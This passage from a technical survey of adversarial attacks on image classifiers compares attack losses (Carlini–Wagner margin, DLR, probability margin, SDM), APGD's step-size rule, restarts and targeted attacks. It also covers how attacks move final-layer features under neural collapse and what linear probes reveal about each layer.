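The changes in the last two rows are averages over randomly chosen target classes. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost nothing. This is clearly right for the success rate, although the L2 change needed on CIFAR-10 nearly doubled. The one-step FGSM attack still fails on distilled networks even when the attacker divides the logits by T, which should restore the gradient. Carlini and Wagner could not explain this failure.

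Carlini and Wagner chose their objective by comparing seven candidates on 1,000 MNIST examples. The margin on the logits succeeded every time, with an average L2 change of 3.47 for random target classes. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time but needed an average change of 4.35. The same margin computed on the softmax probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time, and 18% for the hardest target classes. Logits and softmax probabilities rank the classes in the same order, so the difference between the two margins must come from the gradients.

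The paper's explanation is that no constant c suits a loss based on probabilities. The gradient of such a loss is tiny near the original image, about 2^(−20) on average for cross-entropy, so c must be huge for the search to move at all. The gradient grows to about one half near the adversarial example. The huge c then makes the distance term negligible, and the attack moves quickly towards the nearest misclassification regardless of how far the image is from the original.

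### A loss that ignores scale

The difference between two logits still depends on the scale of the network's outputs. A designer could shrink or enlarge the logits enough to cause numerical trouble again. Croce and Hein removed this dependence with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z_1st − z_3rd)

where the numerator is the margin, and z_1st and z_3rd are the largest and third-largest logits. For (4, 1, 0),

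DLR = −(4 − 1)/(4 − 0) = −0.75

and for (400, 100, 0),

DLR = −(400 − 100)/(400 − 0) = −0.75

Adding the same number to every logit makes no difference either. The loss therefore depends only on the relative positions of the logits, as does the network's decision. It lies between −1 and 0 while the network is right and becomes positive when the network is wrong. While the network is right, the denominator makes the loss higher when the third-highest logit is further below the true class's logit, which focuses the attack on raising the runner-up alone.

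The choice of loss alone can determine whether an attack reveals that a network has no robustness. A CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 93.52% and kept 89.48% under a strong attack that used cross-entropy. The same attack with the DLR loss reduced accuracy to 0.49%, and a version that targeted several wrong classes in turn reduced it to 0.00%.

The choice of loss matters less on average than it can on a single network. Croce and Hein compared three losses on 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness, using their own step-size rule for all three. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the Carlini–Wagner margin and 48.53% with DLR. The margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network and never more than 5 points better, so DLR's main advantage is that its failures are milder. The three losses hardly differed under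 L2 budgets.

DLR is not the best loss everywhere. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, tested 29 leading defended networks and found that DLR was slightly weaker than cross-entropy on several ImageNet models. They proposed the probability margin instead, p_max − p_y, where p_max is the largest probability of any wrong class. Its gradient is a mixture of two others:

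∇(p_max − p_y) = p_y · ∇(−log p_y) + p_max · ∇(log p_max)

The first part pushes the true class down and the second pushes the strongest rival up. For logits of (4, 1, 0), their weights are 0.94 and 0.05, so at first the attack mostly lowers the true class. As the rival gains probability, the weight on raising it grows. This loss beat cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin on all 29 networks. Its lead over the best of the three ranged from 0.03 to 1.56 points and was largest on ImageNet, where it averaged 1.22 points. Xie and colleagues attribute the lead to the softmax denominator, which includes every class, whereas the margin uses two logits and DLR uses three.

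This seems to contradict Carlini and Wagner, whose probability margin failed on more than half of the MNIST examples, but the attacks and the networks differ. PGD uses the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient does no harm unless it rounds to zero, and PGD has no constant c to balance. The 29 networks are adversarially trained, which tends to make networks much less confident. On a saturated network, the probability margin would fail just as cross-entropy does. With logits of (400, 100, 0), for example, it equals −1 and its gradient rounds to zero. The best loss therefore depends on the network under attack, and a tester who does not know how a defence behaves has good reason to try more than one.

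### High loss and still the right label

Another weakness of cross-entropy is that it depends only on the probability of the true class, while the predicted label depends on whether any other class has a higher probability. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a ten-class network. Both rows describe versions of the same image altered within an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| | True class | Strongest wrong class | Cross-entropy loss | Margin (logits) | Result |
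|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | 0.40 | Still correct |
| Version 2 | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | −0.50 | Misclassified |

Version 1 has the higher loss because the true class has lost more probability, but that probability is spread over nine other classes, none of which has overtaken the true class. In version 2, nearly all of the lost probability went to one other class. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select version 1 and fail to change the predicted class.

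When the cross-entropy loss is between log 2 and log K, where K is the number of classes, the loss alone does not determine whether the network misclassifies the image. Below log 2, or 0.69, the true class has more than half of the probability, so the network classifies the image correctly. Above log K, the true class has less than 1/K of the probability, so some other class must have more and the network misclassifies the image. Log K is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

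To find out how often this matters, Liu and colleagues looked for images on which PGD failed and the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded. They found 190 on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. On these images, PGD's failed attempts had an average loss 0.105 higher than Carlini–Wagner's successful ones. Across the networks and comparison attacks they tried, such cases made up between 1.5% and 3% of images. Other losses have an advantage of similar size over cross-entropy on most defended networks, so these cases probably explain a good part of it.

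The logit margin, DLR and the probability margin all avoid this problem because each changes sign exactly when the predicted label changes. The weakness therefore comes from cross-entropy, not from gradient attacks in general.

### SDM and its staged objective

Liu and colleagues aim to maximise the gap in probability between the strongest wrong class and the true class, which Xie and colleagues also use as a loss. Liu and colleagues argue that maximising this gap directly tends to trap the attack at a poor local maximum, because lowering the true class's probability and raising a rival's require moving in partly different directions. Their attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), therefore pursues its goals one at a time, in a repeated cycle of several stages. Each stage has its own loss, starts where the previous one ended and takes the same number of gradient steps.

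The first stage minimises the probability of the true class. An earlier version of the work, *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025), gives the reason for this order: lowering the true class first leaves a smaller set of images for the later stages to search. In every later stage n, while the network is still right, the loss is in essence

(p_max − p_y) / (p_max − p_nth)

where p_nth is the nth-largest probability. The numerator is negative and the denominator positive, so the attack can raise the loss either by closing the gap in the numerator or by pushing the nth class down. In version 1 above, the third-largest probability is 9.83%, and the stage-three loss is −0.100/0.104, or −0.96. If the third class fell to 5% and the top two stayed where they were, the loss would rise to −0.66. Stage by stage, the attack takes probability away from the lesser rivals so that more is available for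 the strongest one. Once the network is wrong, the denominator changes form so that a higher loss still pushes the nth class down.

In stage two, as long as the network classifies the image correctly, the nth class is itself the most probable wrong class. The denominator is then constant and almost zero. Because SDM uses only the sign of the gradient, this stage amounts to gradient ascent on the plain probability margin. From stage three on, the loss resembles DLR computed on probabilities.

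The paper compares SDM with other attacks on adversarially trained networks. The table gives each attack's success rate, averaged over four versions of adversarial training, for a 34-layer residual network and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Each attack took 500 steps in total. The success rates count every misclassified image, including those the network gets wrong without an attack, so they equal 100% minus robust accuracy.

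| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 49.3% | 72.3% | 74.7% |
| APGD | 50.1% | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner, held to the same budget | 52.5% | 75.8% | 77.7% |
| SDM | 54.3% | 77.4% | 80.2% |

APGD is PGD with Croce and Hein's automatic step-size rule. Its scores are close to PGD's and below the Carlini–Wagner attack's, which suggests that it used the cross-entropy loss. If so, much of SDM's lead of about four points over APGD comes from the better loss, and APGD with DLR would have scored closer to SDM. SDM's lead of 1.5 to 2.6 points over the Carlini–Wagner attack is a better estimate of how much the stages add.

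Which attack is strongest also depends on the perturbation budget. Liu and colleagues write that SDM was the strongest attack at every budget they tried, but in their results APGD is ahead on CIFAR-10 from 16/255 upwards (92.93% against 92.63% at 16/255). The differences there are small because every attack succeeds on most images.

An appendix compares SDM with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks used as the standard test of robust accuracy. Averaged over eight defended CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, SDM's success rate was 0.25 percentage points below AutoAttack's, but SDM used only 15% to 20% as much computation. Its success rate was slightly higher than AutoAttack's on the two networks with plain adversarial training and lower on the other six. Replacing APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised AutoAttack's success rate by 0.41 points. On a large ImageNet model, AutoAttack reached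 a 70.52% success rate in 112 hours on one graphics processor, while SDM reached 70.31% in about three hours.

Liu and colleagues describe the number of settings as a limitation of their attack. A user has to choose the total number of steps and divide it into cycles, stages and steps per stage, with no theory to guide the choice. They found good values by trial and warn that new architectures or datasets may need new ones. The choice matters most when there are few steps. With ten steps in total, the success rate was about 3.4 percentage points higher for five stages of two steps than for two stages of five, while with 20 steps the best and worst divisions differed by less than 0.2 points. A poor choice of settings would make a defence look better than it is, which is a drawback in a test meant to treat all defences alike.

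Xie and colleagues provide some independent evidence that stages help. Their full attack uses its early steps to either raise p_max or lower p_y, then increases the difference between them. It left robust accuracy 0.5 to 1.1 points lower than plain PGD with the same probability margin, although it also used a different step-size schedule. On all 29 networks, it came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack and took about 3% as long. Liu and colleagues did not compare SDM with this attack, so it is unknown which is stronger.

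### Step size and number of steps

An attack's strength depends on how well it maximizes its loss, as well as on the loss itself. With large steps, an attack can explore the whole budget but overshoots narrow peaks. With small steps, it climbs reliably but only to the nearest peak. Standard PGD uses one fixed step size. Croce and Hein ran it for 1,000 steps with seven different sizes and found that the loss usually stopped rising after a few steps, whichever size they used. An attack with 1,000 steps may therefore be no stronger than one with 50, so the number of steps alone is a poor measure of a test's quality.

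Their remedy, APGD, starts with very large steps and shrinks them only when progress slows. The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, so a pixel value can cross from one edge of the budget to the other in one step. The attack checks its progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 steps these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack has a long time to explore at first and makes more frequent decisions later. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

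- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

There are 19 steps between steps 22 and 41, for example, so at least 15 must raise the loss to satisfy the 75% rule. If only 12 do, the step size falls from 2ε to ε. The second condition detects an attack that is cycling, with many small rises in the loss followed by large falls.

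After each halving, APGD also returns to the image with the highest loss so far, so that the smaller steps search the area around the best candidate. Each update adds momentum by combining 75% of the new move with 25% of the previous one, which smooths out zigzags. The user chooses only the number of steps. With more steps, APGD explores for longer, so its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

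Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes, on 43 networks. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy, on 37 with the margin and on 35 with DLR. Most of the exceptions were defences that disturb the gradient, where PGD worked best with an extreme step size of 2ε and behaved more like a guided random search. The average gain was modest. With DLR, robust accuracy averaged 48.53% under APGD and 50.47% under the best single version of PGD. Changing APGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average by more than five points, so the loss mattered more than the step-size rule on these networks.

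A well-chosen loss can also make up for a small number of steps. Yu and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD with their rescaled loss and a shrinking step size on one of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks they tested. This attack lowered the network's accuracy to 65.95%. AutoAttack, which takes at least 4,900 steps, lowered it to 65.87%.

Comparisons at small step counts can be unfair. Liu and colleagues report that SDM does well with 20 steps or fewer while APGD performs poorly, but they divided APGD's steps among five restarts, so a total of 20 left only four for each run. APGD begins with deliberately oversized steps and can make little progress in four. A single run of 20 steps would have been a fairer test.

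### Starting points, restarts and targets

An attack that starts at the original image always follows the same path. Starting from a random point within the budget lets the attacker try a different path on each run and count an image as misclassified if any run succeeds. Extra restarts can therefore lower robust accuracy but never raise it. If each run had an independent 10% chance of success on some image, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of ten runs succeeded. The gain is small when most images are misclassified in nearly every run or in almost none.

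Carlini and Wagner adapted the idea to minimum-norm attacks. They drew each new starting point from a ball around the original image, with a radius equal to the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. As the attack finds closer examples, the ball shrinks and the search concentrates on changes smaller than the current best.

Aiming at different wrong classes usually works better than restarting at random. Croce and Hein ran APGD with DLR on 36 defended networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, both untargeted with five random restarts and targeted once at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. For the targeted runs, they replaced the runner-up's logit in the numerator with the target's and adjusted the denominator to match. The targeted attack left lower robust accuracy on 35 of the 36 networks. On the adversarially trained network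 by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy was 44.28% under the targeted attack and 46.03% under the untargeted one. The largest difference was on a network where the targeted attack left 35.93% and the untargeted one 48.41%. The targeted attack used nine runs rather than five, but four extra random restarts could not plausibly explain a 12-point difference.

The likely reason is that a restart changes only the starting point, while a new target changes the loss surface. Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD reaches almost the same loss from 100,000 different starting points, so further random starts added little. An untargeted attack pushes toward whichever wrong class currently has the highest score, which may not be the class whose boundary is closest. On MNIST, however, random restarts did better on six of nine networks, and the two methods tied on one.

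Different attacks also succeed on different images. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Liu and colleagues found that PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack had nearly equal success rates, but each defeated between 1.5% and 2% of the images that the other could not. Combining attacks therefore gives a lower robust accuracy than any one of them alone, though adding more attacks eventually makes little difference. Xie and colleagues ran 17 attacks one after another on ten leading CIFAR-10 networks and counted every image that any attack defeated. The resulting robust accuracy was only 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points below AutoAttack's on nine of the networks and 0.99 points below on the tenth.

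## Are the final-layer features erased or moved to another class?

An attack that changes the predicted label might scatter the final-layer features or move them to where another class's features lie. To tell which happened, researchers need to know where each class's features lie before the attack. Late in ordinary training, networks arrange these features in a very regular pattern called neural collapse. Su and colleagues used this pattern as a reference and found that PGD mostly moves the features toward a wrong class.

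### Neural collapse

Training usually continues after a network has learned to label every training image correctly. Papyan and colleagues found four properties that emerge in this late phase, and *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) reviews the research on them. Below, μ_k is the average of the features of class k, and μ_G is the average over all classes.

1. The features of each class gather at one point, so h(x) approaches μ_k for every training image x of class k.
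2. The class means are all equally far from μ_G, and the angle between any two of them, seen from μ_G, is the same.
3. Each class's row of weights in the last linear layer points in the same direction as μ_k − μ_G.
4. The network gives each image the label of the class whose mean is nearest to its features.

The second property fixes the angle. Let u_1 to u_K be arrows of length 1 from the centre to the K class means. They sum to zero, because the centre is the average of the means. If c is the cosine of the angle between any two arrows, then

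0 = |u_1 + … + u_K|² = K + K(K − 1)c, so c = −1/(K − 1)

For ten classes, c is −1/9 and the angle is 96.38°. For three classes, the angle is 120° and the means form an equilateral triangle. No arrangement of K directions puts every pair at a larger angle. The shape formed by the means is a simplex, and its corners are called vertices.

Tight, well-separated clusters may not protect against attacks, because they are formed by the features of natural images, and an attacked image is not a natural image. Papyan and colleagues originally suggested that such clusters do protect, and *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) similarly calls a network extremely robust when it maps all images of a class to nearly the same features. Much of the theory cannot be used to predict what happens when pixels change, because it treats the features as free variables,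 detached from the image and the earlier layers.

### Where the attacked features go

Su and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, a VGG11 and a ResNet18, for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. This was long enough for neural collapse to appear. They then attacked the training images with PGD. For CIFAR, they used either the usual settings for an L-infinity budget of 8/255 or ten steps of 15/255 within an L2 budget of 128/255. As a control, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, which typically has the same L2 norm as the largest change the L-infinity budget allows.

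The noise barely changed the structure, but after the attack, the features of each true class no longer clustered at a single point, and the class means no longer formed a simplex. The disruption grew steadily as the perturbation budget rose from 2/255 to 8/255.

An attack that moved the features to other classes could also produce this result, which looks like erasure. Suppose an attack sent the dog images in equal numbers to the other nine vertices. Every dog feature vector would lie exactly at a vertex, but the group's mean would be −u_dog/9, close to the centre.

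Su and colleagues regrouped the attacked features by the label the network now gave them. The mean of each new group pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean mean of that class. They give 0.2 radians, or about 11°, as a reference value for these deviations, whereas two different classes are 96° apart. The means had uneven lengths, so the features matched the wrong class in direction but not in distance from the centre. They call this "cluster leaping".

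The result is not obvious, because cross-entropy gives the attack no reason to prefer any particular wrong class. In a fully collapsed ten-class network, an image at the dog vertex has the same probability for all nine wrong classes. The gradient at the features therefore points straight away from the dog vertex. The point on the opposite side of the centre is about 84° from every wrong class, and its loss is higher than at any wrong vertex. If s is the logit of a class at its own vertex, measured from the average logit, then

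loss at a wrong vertex = log(9 + e^(10s/9))

loss at the opposite point = log(1 + 9e^(10s/9))

With s = 9, these are 10.0 and 12.2. An attack that only maximised the loss at a fixed distance from the centre would end between the wrong classes.

The attacked features end up near another class's vertex partly because the gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, so a class with a slight lead soon dominates. But this doesn't explain why the features stay close to that vertex. Once "cat" dominates in an attack on a dog image, the gradient points from the dog vertex to the cat vertex, and a long move in that direction passes the cat vertex and can end as much as 42° away from the cat direction. The earlier layers probably explain the rest. Training has made them map images to features near ten vertices, and an attacker who changes only pixels can reach only the features that those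 layers produce.

Untargeted attacks also leave the predicted classes with unequal numbers of images, which disturbs the measures of collapse. Su and colleagues avoided this with a circular targeted attack, in which the target for each image was the next class, and the target for images of the last class was the first. The attack succeeded on every image. The means of the attacked groups again had equal angles between them and lined up with the target classes' weight rows. On CIFAR-10 the means' lengths still differed, and the features within each group did not converge to one point. Su and colleagues write in their introduction that the attacked points lie almost exactly at the target vertex, which is true of the average direction but too strong for individual images.

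The features' move to another class probably also depends on the attack continuing after the label has changed. PGD runs all its steps even if the first one changes the label. A minimum-norm attack stops just past the decision boundary, so in a collapsed network its features would be misclassified but only about halfway to the other class's vertex, roughly 48° away from it.

In *FG-UAP*, Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022) searched for a single perturbation that, when added to every ImageNet image, turns the final-layer features away from their original direction. With an L-infinity budget of 10/255, it changed the labels of 91.5% to 98.5% of the images on six convolutional networks. The features of different images gathered around one direction, which Ye and colleagues describe as a stronger collapse. This is compatible with the loss of structure in the other experiment, because there each image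 had its own perturbation and two dogs could go to different classes. The universal attack comes closer to erasure because it leaves less to tell the classes apart, though small differences within the group could still identify the original class.

Attackers can also prepare such a move during training. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), the attacker adds a trigger and a false label to a small share of the CIFAR-10 training images. The features of triggered images from the other nine classes then lie in a compact region near the target class's mean. Neural collapse helps this attack because training draws the features of all images with the target's label towards one point.

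### Robust training, with and without collapse

Adversarial training keeps the attacked features from moving to another class on the images used for training. Su and colleagues trained the same two network designs on PGD examples until the networks labelled every clean and every attacked training image correctly. The clean and attacked features then each formed a simplex, and the angle between the two sets of class means fell to almost zero, so the simplices nearly coincided. The attacked features were more widely spread around the vertices than the clean ones. Classifying images by the nearest class mean was also robust to the attack.

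Part of this follows from the perfect training accuracy. Once a network labels attacked images as confidently as clean ones, whatever causes collapse on the clean images should also act on the attacked ones. On test images, though, robust accuracy was below 40%, and the attacked features did not form a simplex.

TRADES, a training method from 2019, gives robustness without collapse. It minimises

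cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x), f(x̄))

where f(x) is the list of class probabilities for the clean image and x̄ is an attacked version of it. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two lists of probabilities differ and is zero when they are equal. The first term rewards the right label on the clean image, and the second penalises any change in the probabilities under attack. PGD produces x̄ by maximising the second term. The constant β sets the balance between the two, and Su and colleagues used β = 6.

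Both terms approached zero during training, so the networks fitted the clean and attacked training images. But the measures of collapse, which shrink as features collapse, were about ten times as large as under adversarial training, and the class means did not approach a simplex. Collapse is therefore not necessary for robustness. It is not sufficient either, because ordinary training produces collapsed features that PGD can easily move.

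### The layers before the leap

Su and colleagues applied the nearest-mean rule at every layer to see how the attack's effect develops inside the network. They computed each class's mean from clean training images and gave each attacked image the label of the nearest mean. In ordinarily trained networks, the rule correctly labeled about 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at early layers, on both training and test images, but this accuracy disappeared in later layers. Clean and attacked images also showed the same degree of collapse at the early layers, so the attack had hardly changed the arrangement of features there.

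PGD attacked the network's final output, so the 40% is not a robust accuracy in the usual sense. An attack on the nearest-mean rule itself would probably succeed far more often. The rule probably also classifies clean images poorly at early layers, so 40% may be most of what it could score. Surprisingly, it scored lower at the layers of adversarially trained networks, but Su and colleagues warn that the two figures are not directly comparable, and the two kinds of network faced different attacks. Linear probes are a more sensitive test of what the features still contain.

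All these results come from two convolutional designs, images no larger than 160 by 160 pixels and at most 100 classes. Most of the measurements use training images, while a real attacker usually alters images the network has never seen. On test images, even the clean features of an ordinarily trained network do not fully collapse, so attacked features match the wrong class's vertex less exactly.

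### Does compression cause the fragility?

If the last layers squeeze each class into a small region, this compression may explain why networks are fragile. But researchers use "compression" to mean several different things, which need separate tests.

Neural collapse alone cannot be the explanation, because the same clean features are compatible with any degree of robustness. Alqithami (2026) proves this in *CÆNL* with four points arranged in a square, two from each class. The network's features change gradually from left to right, except for a narrow spike next to each point. A tiny shift moves a point onto its spike and changes its predicted class, and the spikes can be as narrow as one likes. Without the spikes, the four points have the same features and logits, but the nearest decision boundary is a quarter of the square's width away.

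Alqithami also trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with a penalty that makes each class more compact relative to the distances between classes. These networks had near-zero accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, so compactness gave no useful protection. The result doesn't show that compactness did harm, because undefended networks also score near zero.

Designers of defences disagree about whether the simplex helps. *3D-ANC* (2025) imposes equal angles between class centres to protect classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds. *CCAR* (2026) argues that the simplex spreads information across all dimensions, and replaces it with a structure that confines the information to separate blocks. Compression can also make a network too insensitive to changes in its input. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) that they could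 alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing the network's hidden activations.

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, define compression by an angle in the space of images, not by the final-layer features. They consider an image and the nearest image of another class, and say an ideal classifier would change its label halfway between the two. The angle, θ, is between the line joining the images and the gradient of the difference between the two classes' logits. Moving along the line changes this difference only cos θ times as much as moving the same distance along the gradient. An attacker who follows the gradient can therefore change the label by moving about cos θ times as far as they would have to along the line.

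For two random directions in d dimensions, cos θ is typically about 1/√d. Gao and colleagues prove a gap of this order between the robustness of the ideal classifier and that of networks, mostly linear ones, that fit randomly generated data. The ideal classifier tolerates changes whose length grows with √d, while a change of constant length is enough to fool the network.

Their experiments support the theory best where the data match its assumptions. In 18 linear networks with 12 inputs, the theory predicted an average ratio of 0.33 between the network's robustness and the ideal classifier's, and the trained networks gave 0.36. The evidence from real images is much weaker:

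- On five MNIST digits, cos θ at the original image was between 0.22 and 0.33, but the attack needed between 0.25 and 0.82 of the ideal classifier's distance. A prediction that followed the gradient along the whole line came close on four of the five.
- On four ImageNet photographs of English springers, the theory predicted that changes with L2 norms of about 2.8 to 7.6 would produce the label "Afghan hound". The attack's changes all had norms between 5.80 and 5.87, so the prediction was right about the general size but not about the differences between images.

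Calling this a root cause is also a problem, because for a linear classifier with its boundary halfway between the two images, a small cos θ is equivalent to a short distance to the boundary. The theory usefully describes the fragility, but it does not explain why training produces gradients that point away from the other class.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes adversarial examples to patterns in the data that predict an image's class well but change under tiny perturbations. Networks learn these patterns because they improve accuracy. Gao and colleagues object that the data cannot be the whole cause, citing later work in which networks trained on robust patterns were still highly fragile under stronger attacks.

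The best causal evidence concerns the compression of weights. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) trained networks in which a few neurons or directions dominate each layer, which makes the networks easier to shrink. If the squares of a layer's weights sum to 100 and the layer spreads that total evenly over 100 directions, it stretches a change along any of them by a factor of 1. If it spreads the total evenly over only four directions, it stretches a change along any of those by a factor of 5, which an attacker can exploit.

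In a small MNIST network whose total weight size stayed fixed, accuracy under attack fell sharply as the weights became more concentrated. The attacks lined up with the weights' dominant directions and moved the features further relative to their original length. Barsbey and colleagues found the same loss of robustness in a ResNet18, in vision transformers and under adversarial training. It persisted when they froze a network's layers and trained a new last linear layer for a different dataset, so the weakness must lie at least partly in the features. Concentrating the weights also made networks vulnerable to universal perturbations, while enlarging them did not. Dominant directions in the weights could produce these perturbations without the neural collapse to which Ye and colleagues attribute them.

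These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation because they vary the supposed cause and measure the effect. But they concentrated the weights throughout the network, not just in its last layers. For ordinarily trained networks, the researchers also used a quarter of the usual budget to make the differences visible. At the full budget, the networks with evenly spread weights would probably have failed almost completely too. Concentrated weights therefore seem to worsen a network's fragility, but are unlikely to be its main cause.

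## Do earlier layers still recognise the original object?

An attack on a network's output moves the final-layer features towards a wrong class, but the image passes through many layers first. Su and colleagues could still match about 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 images to the mean features of the right class at early layers. Linear probes, each trained on a single layer, show more precisely where the right class can no longer be identified from the features.

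### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to track how well a linear classifier can separate the classes at each layer of a network, according to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026). To build a probe for layer l, a researcher freezes the trained network, runs labelled images through it and records the layer's activations, h_l(x). The researcher then trains a table of weights W_l and a list of constants b_l so that the scores

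z_l = W_l h_l(x) + b_l

are highest for the right class. This is the same calculation as in the network's own last linear layer, but applied earlier. The network's weights stay fixed, so the probe can use only what the layer already computes.

Probes on early layers make many mistakes even on clean images, because those layers respond mostly to edges and textures. An attack's damage to a layer is therefore best measured by how much the probe's accuracy drops between clean and attacked images. If accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, the attack has done little damage to that layer, even though 55% would be a poor score for the whole network.

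### Attacking the output

Fort and Lakshminarayanan applied this test to a ResNet152, a 152-layer residual network, pretrained on ImageNet. They trained it further on CIFAR-10, then fitted a probe to each intermediate layer in one pass through the training images. They attacked the full classifier 128 times within an L-infinity limit of 8/255, each time targeting a particular wrong class.

On clean images, probe accuracy rose from layer to layer. On attacked images, it was only slightly lower at every layer except the very last ones, where it collapsed. The probability that the probes gave to the target class also rose only in those last layers. The attacked images therefore did not gradually become more like the target class as they passed through the network.

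With 128 images, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest drop in accuracy at the early layers, but not the difference between the early and last layers. It also covers only one network, and training on ImageNet may have made that network's middle layers unusually informative.

After an ordinary attack, Ganeshan and colleagues could reconstruct the original image from a late layer, and they also found traces of the original class in the output. The network tended either to predict a class similar in meaning to the original or to predict a very different one but still give the original a comparatively high probability.

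### Attacking a single layer

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also altered the pixels to fool the probe at one layer, then measured the accuracy of the probes at all the others. They show results for attacks on layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53, based on 512 attacks at the same budget.

Probe accuracy fell to 0% at the attacked layer, but the attack mainly affected nearby layers. The layers formed roughly early, middle and late groups, and an attack on one group did not generally fool the probes in the others.

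The middle layers are therefore not robust to attack. Their probes still work when an attack targets the output, because that attack is not optimised to change their predictions, but they fail completely when an attack targets them.

An attack can fool the probe on an early layer while probes on later layers still find the right class. The later layers receive all their information through the early one, so the early activations must have contained the class in a form that the early probe could not read.

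### Evidence that the early layers are to blame

Siddiqui and Breuel, in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, came to what looks like the opposite conclusion, that vulnerability arises mainly in the early layers. As part of their evidence, they took activation vectors from 100 random positions in each of 1,000 images, after each of four blocks of a ResNet50, and mapped them in two dimensions. The vectors from clean and attacked images had clearly different distributions after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. In an adversarially trained network, the two distributions nearly coincided at every block.

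Their other evidence comes from retraining parts of a network. They divided each network into six modules, reset the modules on one side of a cut-off point and retrained those while the rest stayed frozen. They then attacked the resulting network with 200 steps of PGD. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar for two VGG networks and two residual networks:

| Original training | Modules retrained | Images used for retraining | Outcome |
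|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Early | Attacked and clean | Robustness improves strongly |
| Ordinary | Late only | Attacked and clean | Little robustness |
| Adversarial | First two | Clean | Robustness disappears, clean accuracy barely changes |
| Adversarial | Late only | Clean | Robustness largely remains |

In a ResNet18, the gains built up over the first seven layers and then levelled off. The first layer contributed the most, but no single layer was decisive.

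Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that retraining the early layers is necessary and sufficient for robustness. This conclusion fits their CIFAR-10 results better than their ImageNet results. On ImageNet, they tested only a ResNet50, using a form of adversarial training that needs less compute, and the middle modules also mattered a great deal. They suggest this is partly because the network's first modules contain few of its weights.

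### Why the findings are compatible

An attack can shift the activations at an earlier layer while the class remains readable there. Suppose a middle layer has three features. Dog pictures give (1, 0, 0), cat pictures give (0, 1, 0), and the third feature stays at zero for all natural images. If an attack changes a dog picture's activations to (1, 0, 0.1), the first two features still identify it as a dog.

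The attacked pictures are now easy to distinguish from all clean ones, as in Siddiqui and Breuel's maps. But a probe that compares the first two features still labels them "dog", as in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's experiment. Now suppose the next layer computes two features:

dog score = first feature − 10 × third feature

cat score = second feature + 10 × third feature

A clean dog picture gives (1, 0), but the attacked one gives (0, 1), the same as a clean cat picture. The next layer turns a shift of length 0.1 into one of length 1.41. Ordinary training would not have corrected the weight of 10, because the third feature is zero on every training image.

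Retraining the second layer on attacked images could reduce the weight of 10 to zero, which would stop this particular attack, but the attacker would then look for pixel changes that alter the first two features instead. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's attacks on single layers suggest that such changes usually exist, since every probe they attacked directly fell to 0% accuracy. The comparison is not exact, because a probe is much simpler than a set of retrained modules and they trained their probes on clean images. But in both cases the new layers depend on frozen early layers whose outputs an attacker can manipulate.

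After an attack on the output, probes can usually still read the class from the middle layers. But the retraining experiment shows that better late layers cannot make the network robust, because the attacker can adapt to them.

### Where the shift grows

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured this growth from layer to layer. For a clean image and an altered version of it, they calculated

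d_k = (squared length of the change at layer k) / (number of activations at layer k)

A_k = d_(k+1) / d_k

where A_k is the growth between one layer and the next. In the example above, d is 0.01/3 at the middle layer and 2/2 at the next, so the growth is 300. Yun and colleagues also altered images in harmless ways to find out how much growth is normal at each step.

Averaged over 12 combinations of dataset and network, about 88% of attacked images exceeded the normal growth in at least one step, compared with about 4% of harmlessly altered images. On average, the largest step accounted for 70% of the total growth. This probably overstates how concentrated the growth is, because the total is a sum of the growth factors, whereas growth multiplies from layer to layer. For example, if the factors are 10, 2, 2, 2 and 2, the largest is 56% of the sum but contributes only 45% of the growth on a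 logarithmic scale.

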